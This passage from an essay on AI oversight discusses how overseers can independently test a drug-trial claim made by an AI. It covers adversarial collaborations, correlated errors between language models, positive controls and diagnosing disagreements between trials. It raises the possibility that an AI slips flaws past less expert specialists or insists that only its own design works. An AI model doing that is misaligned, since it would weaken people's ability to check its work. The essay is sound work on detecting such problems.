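The trial of X should be less sensitive to such choices. "Moral behaviour" can mean many things, whereas a dose of X and a surgical complication are fairly specific. The teams in both studies could also use only short online experiments. The overseers want to know whether a flaw in one design created a fall of three percentage points, not the average result of every possible trial, and one different design may be enough to show that. But these studies are a strong reason not to rewrite guidelines based on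 a single design, even one that everybody involved considers good.

### Tests that opponents agree on

The overseers could have the AI and the sceptical specialists design the experiment together instead of commissioning a rival design. Researchers call this joint work an adversarial collaboration. It should prevent the losing side from complaining that the test was unfair.

The Cogitate group tried this with two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central role. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and predicts that it will be found mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design two experiments, according to *An open multi-center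 MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in 2023 as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

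*Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the experiment, in which researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people with three techniques. Both sides had agreed beforehand what would count as a pass or a fail. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity both when an image appeared and when it disappeared, but the second burst was missing. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony at the back of the brain, which was also missing.

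Neither theory's supporters abandoned it. The consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. The commentary *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* judged that integrated information theory may not have won but its rival did worse. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published plans to test the two theories again in mice and non-human primates (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

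The collaboration was still useful, because each theory now has a failed prediction that its own supporters had accepted as a fair test. It settled less than it might have because a theory of consciousness makes many predictions, and its supporters can give up one and keep the rest. The claim about X is much narrower, so if the AI agrees that a certain trial would detect a fall from 10% to 7%, and the trial finds no fall, little of the claim is left to defend.

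Another agreed test concerned precognition. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could guess which of two curtains on a screen would hide an erotic picture, although a computer chose the position only after they had guessed. They were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sceptics blamed loose research practices and the habit of publishing only positive results. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023) describes the Transparent Psi Project, in which several laboratories repeated the experiment. A panel that included believers and sceptics agreed on the procedure, and the laboratories sent their data straight to a public archive so that nobody could secretly drop a session with unfavourable results. In the repeated experiment, the guesses were right 49.89% of the time.

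The project repeated Bem's design, which was reasonable because sceptics mainly suspected problems in how researchers had collected, analysed and published the data. Strict control of those steps removed the suspected flaw. Such control would not help with the fever rule, which is part of the protocol.

An adversarial collaboration has a further weakness when one side knows much more than the other. The AI could suggest a flawed detail that the specialists don't know enough to question, and both sides would then approve the flawed design. It is safer for both sides to agree on what the result would mean, and to leave the design to people who have not discussed it with the AI.

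### Choosing the designers

The designers of the second test will probably use AI themselves, and the more often different models make the same mistakes, the less independent that test will be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models erred at random, they would do so a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

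Both studies used models that are now old, and most of their evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, not from experiment designs. Tu and colleagues' more recent laboratory benchmark is consistent with their findings, since its agents agreed with one another more than with the measurements. None of these studies measures how much of f two AI designers would share. The 45% in the table assumes that they share half, which doesn't seem too pessimistic for two leading models that have read the same published trials.

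Using human designers doesn't remove the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies can share errors through common methods, assumptions and reviewer biases, as well as through the models that produce them. They describe ten papers that all seem to show that an AI is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten can be wrong. Similarly, two teams of surgeons who have never met may both assume that a patient without a fever doesn't have the complication.

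The overseers could therefore appoint two teams that differ as much as possible. One might be pharmacologists and nurses who sketch their design before they consult any model. A statistician from outside surgery could lead the other, which would use a model from a different developer. When both designs are finished, someone compares them with the AI's design and lists everything all three share, just as OPERA and ICARUS shared a beam and a satellite link. If all three rely on ward doctors to notice the complication, at least one team should find another way to count it.

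### Handing over the claim

The teams should receive the claim without the AI's protocol or the reasoning behind it. The claim has to include the dose of X, when patients take it, which patients it should help and how large the effect should be. Otherwise, a team could test the wrong dose and refute a claim the AI never made.

The claim given to the teams needs careful wording, because it can contain a flaw just as the design can. If the AI writes that X "reduces diagnosed complications", a team may count diagnoses and so bring back the fever rule. Someone other than the AI should restate the claim in terms of what happens to patients. It also helps to ask the teams a neutral question, as Landy and colleagues did. Here, the question would be whether X raises, lowers or doesn't change the number of patients who develop the complication within 90 days.

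At least one designer should try to prove the claim wrong. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that AI systems should search for ways a claim can fail instead of building the best case for it. Researchers have long known they should do this, but they preferred to spend the time on new papers. Now that an AI can attempt a refutation with almost no time or money, Fa and Culjak think researchers have little excuse for skipping it.

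Fa and Culjak write mainly about analyzing existing data. They describe POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis. It did about as well as expert biologists in much less time, but it works only with existing databases. Tests that could refute X would be easy to design but expensive to run. The overseers could ask for fifty experiment designs that could show X is useless, have people discard the weak ones, and run one or two of the rest.

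A designer who wants to refute the claim may bias the test against it, for instance by enrolling patients who are likely to stop taking their tablets. The AI should therefore review the finished design before the trial begins and state in writing how likely the trial is to detect the effect. The designers answer each objection but have the final say. This review doesn't compromise the design's independence as long as the designers accept only changes whose purpose they understand.

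The overseers should then run at least two designs that differ in how they find complications and, if possible, in what they compare. The AI's trial can be one of them. In a second, a team might scan every patient ten days after surgery. In a third, the team might take patients who already use X, randomly assign half to stop before the operation, and count how many in each group return to hospital within 90 days. A rule about fever could not easily affect all three.

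It is best to assign patients at random to the different designs, as Landy and Huber's teams did with their participants. If the results then disagree, the overseers can rule out differences between the groups of patients as the cause.

### Using a disagreement to find the flaw

Suppose the AI's trial records complications in 7% of patients on X and 10% on placebo, while a trial that scans everyone finds 10% in both groups. If the second design is sound and sensitive enough, the probability that X works, given both results, is about 4%, slightly below the specialists' original 5%. It is still worth finding out why the trials disagree, because if X works and the second trial missed the effect, stopping there would mean rejecting a drug that could prevent 3,000 complications a year.

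They can list the differences between the two designs and test them one at a time. Huber and colleagues recommend this kind of controlled variation to find out which features matter. Three broad features of their 45 designs explained only about 6% of the variation in effects, so comparing finished studies is unlikely to reveal the cause. Several of the differences between the drug trials can be tested without new patients.

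| The AI's trial | The second trial | How to test whether this explains the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors test only patients with a fever | Doctors scan every patient | Count the second trial's complications again, leaving out patients who had no fever |
| 30 days of follow-up | 90 days | Count only the first 30 days of the second trial |
| Hospitals that the AI chose | Hospitals chosen at random | Run the second design in some of the AI's hospitals |
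| First dose before surgery | First dose after surgery | Assign new patients at random to one time or the other |

If leaving out patients without a fever changes the second trial's results from 10% and 10% to 7% and 10%, the overseers have found the flaw, and the AI's result is no evidence either way about whether X works. If changing the time of the first dose produces the benefit in a trial that scans everyone, the AI was right and the second team misunderstood the claim. The overseers should decide in advance to run all of these checks, because people tend to stop looking for faults in a result they like.

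Two positive results deserve some of the same attention. If one trial shows a fall of three percentage points and the other a fall of one, a flaw may have exaggerated the larger benefit. The true benefit might then be too small to justify changing the guidelines.

### If the second test is too blunt

The best argument against independent redesign is that people who know less than the AI may design a test that can't detect a real effect. A true claim would then fail, and the overseers would blame the AI's design when the fault was in their own. For example, MINOS, an American experiment earlier than OPERA and independent of it, timed neutrinos over a similar distance and found them slightly faster than light, but its measurement was too imprecise to settle the dispute. The figures in Antonello and colleagues' paper show that the measurement was compatible with both the speed of light and the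 speed that OPERA later reported.

Some insensitive tests are easy to recognise. A trial of X with 800 patients would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7% at the 1% level. If it followed a positive result from the AI's trial and found no significant effect, the probability that X works would drop only from 30% to 26%. The overseers can calculate this beforehand and decline to pay for the trial.

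A hidden weakness in a large trial, such as giving X too late to work, is harder to notice. A positive control can reveal it if the control's effect is about as large as the one predicted for X. Suppose earlier trials have firmly established that a half dose of drug Y lowers the complication rate from 10% to 7%, the same drop the AI predicts for X. The new trial would then include a third group of patients who receive the half dose of Y, which makes the trial 50% larger.

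Suppose the overseers think there is a 40% chance that the new design is too insensitive. A sensitive design would detect a three-point fall 90% of the time, and an insensitive one only 5% of the time. The AI's trial raised the probability that X works to 30%, but the new trial finds no benefit from X. The table excludes flaws in the new trial that would favour X.

| What the new trial shows about Y | Probability that X works |
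|---|---|
| No Y group | 16% |
| The trial detects the benefit of Y | 5% |
| The trial misses the benefit of Y | 27% |

If the trial detects Y but not X, the AI can no longer say that the trial wasn't sensitive enough to detect an effect of the size it predicted for X. If the trial misses both, the overseers have learned almost nothing about X and should fix the design before they try again. A full dose of Y, which lowers the rate to 6%, would be a less useful comparison because a trial could detect that larger effect and still miss the one the AI predicts.

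Cogitate's failure to find the burst of activity is convincing for a similar reason. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared, and that other parts of the brain responded clearly when it disappeared. The equipment could therefore detect activity in the right place and at the right moment, so poor sensitivity can't explain the missing burst.

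A trial that detects a known effect can still miss the disputed one if the two effects need different conditions. If drug Y works when given after surgery but drug X has to be in the blood before the first incision, a trial that gives both drugs afterwards will detect Y and miss X. The AI should therefore comment on the design before the trial. If it predicted a 90% chance of success, it can't easily blame a negative result on the timing of the dose. If it objected to the timing and the designers ignored it, a negative result should be treated as much weaker evidence against X.

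### If only the AI's design could detect the effect

The AI may object to every alternative and insist that only its own design is sensitive enough. That could be true, since in physics, for example, an effect may be so small that only one instrument can measure it. The overseers then can't get an independent result of the usual kind, and repeating the trial won't raise the probability much above 30%.

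They can still test the AI's design on drugs whose effects they already know. A half dose of Y should produce a positive result. A drug that lowers fever but certainly does not prevent the complication should produce a negative result, and a positive one would mean the design is flawed. If both results are correct, f should fall. A fall from 10% to 1% would raise the probability that X works to 70%, but two correct results would not justify a fall that large, because X could interfere with the measurements in a way the other two drugs do not.

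The overseers can also ask what else would be true if X worked. After OPERA's announcement, the physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy by giving off pairs of electrons and positrons. Antonello and colleagues report that ICARUS searched for such pairs and found none. If Cohen and Glashow were right, any excess speed was at most about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported. The search did not rely on timing, so a timing fault could not affect it.

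For X, the AI might predict that patients on the drug will need fewer repeat operations, or that a larger dose will prevent more complications. A team that has not seen the AI's design can test either prediction. Such predictions should be easier to find for a drug than for a neutrino. Complications make people ill, so 3,000 fewer a year should show up in more than one kind of record. If the AI claims a benefit that large but says it will appear only in its own protocol's tests, the overseers should ask whether patients would notice any benefit at all.
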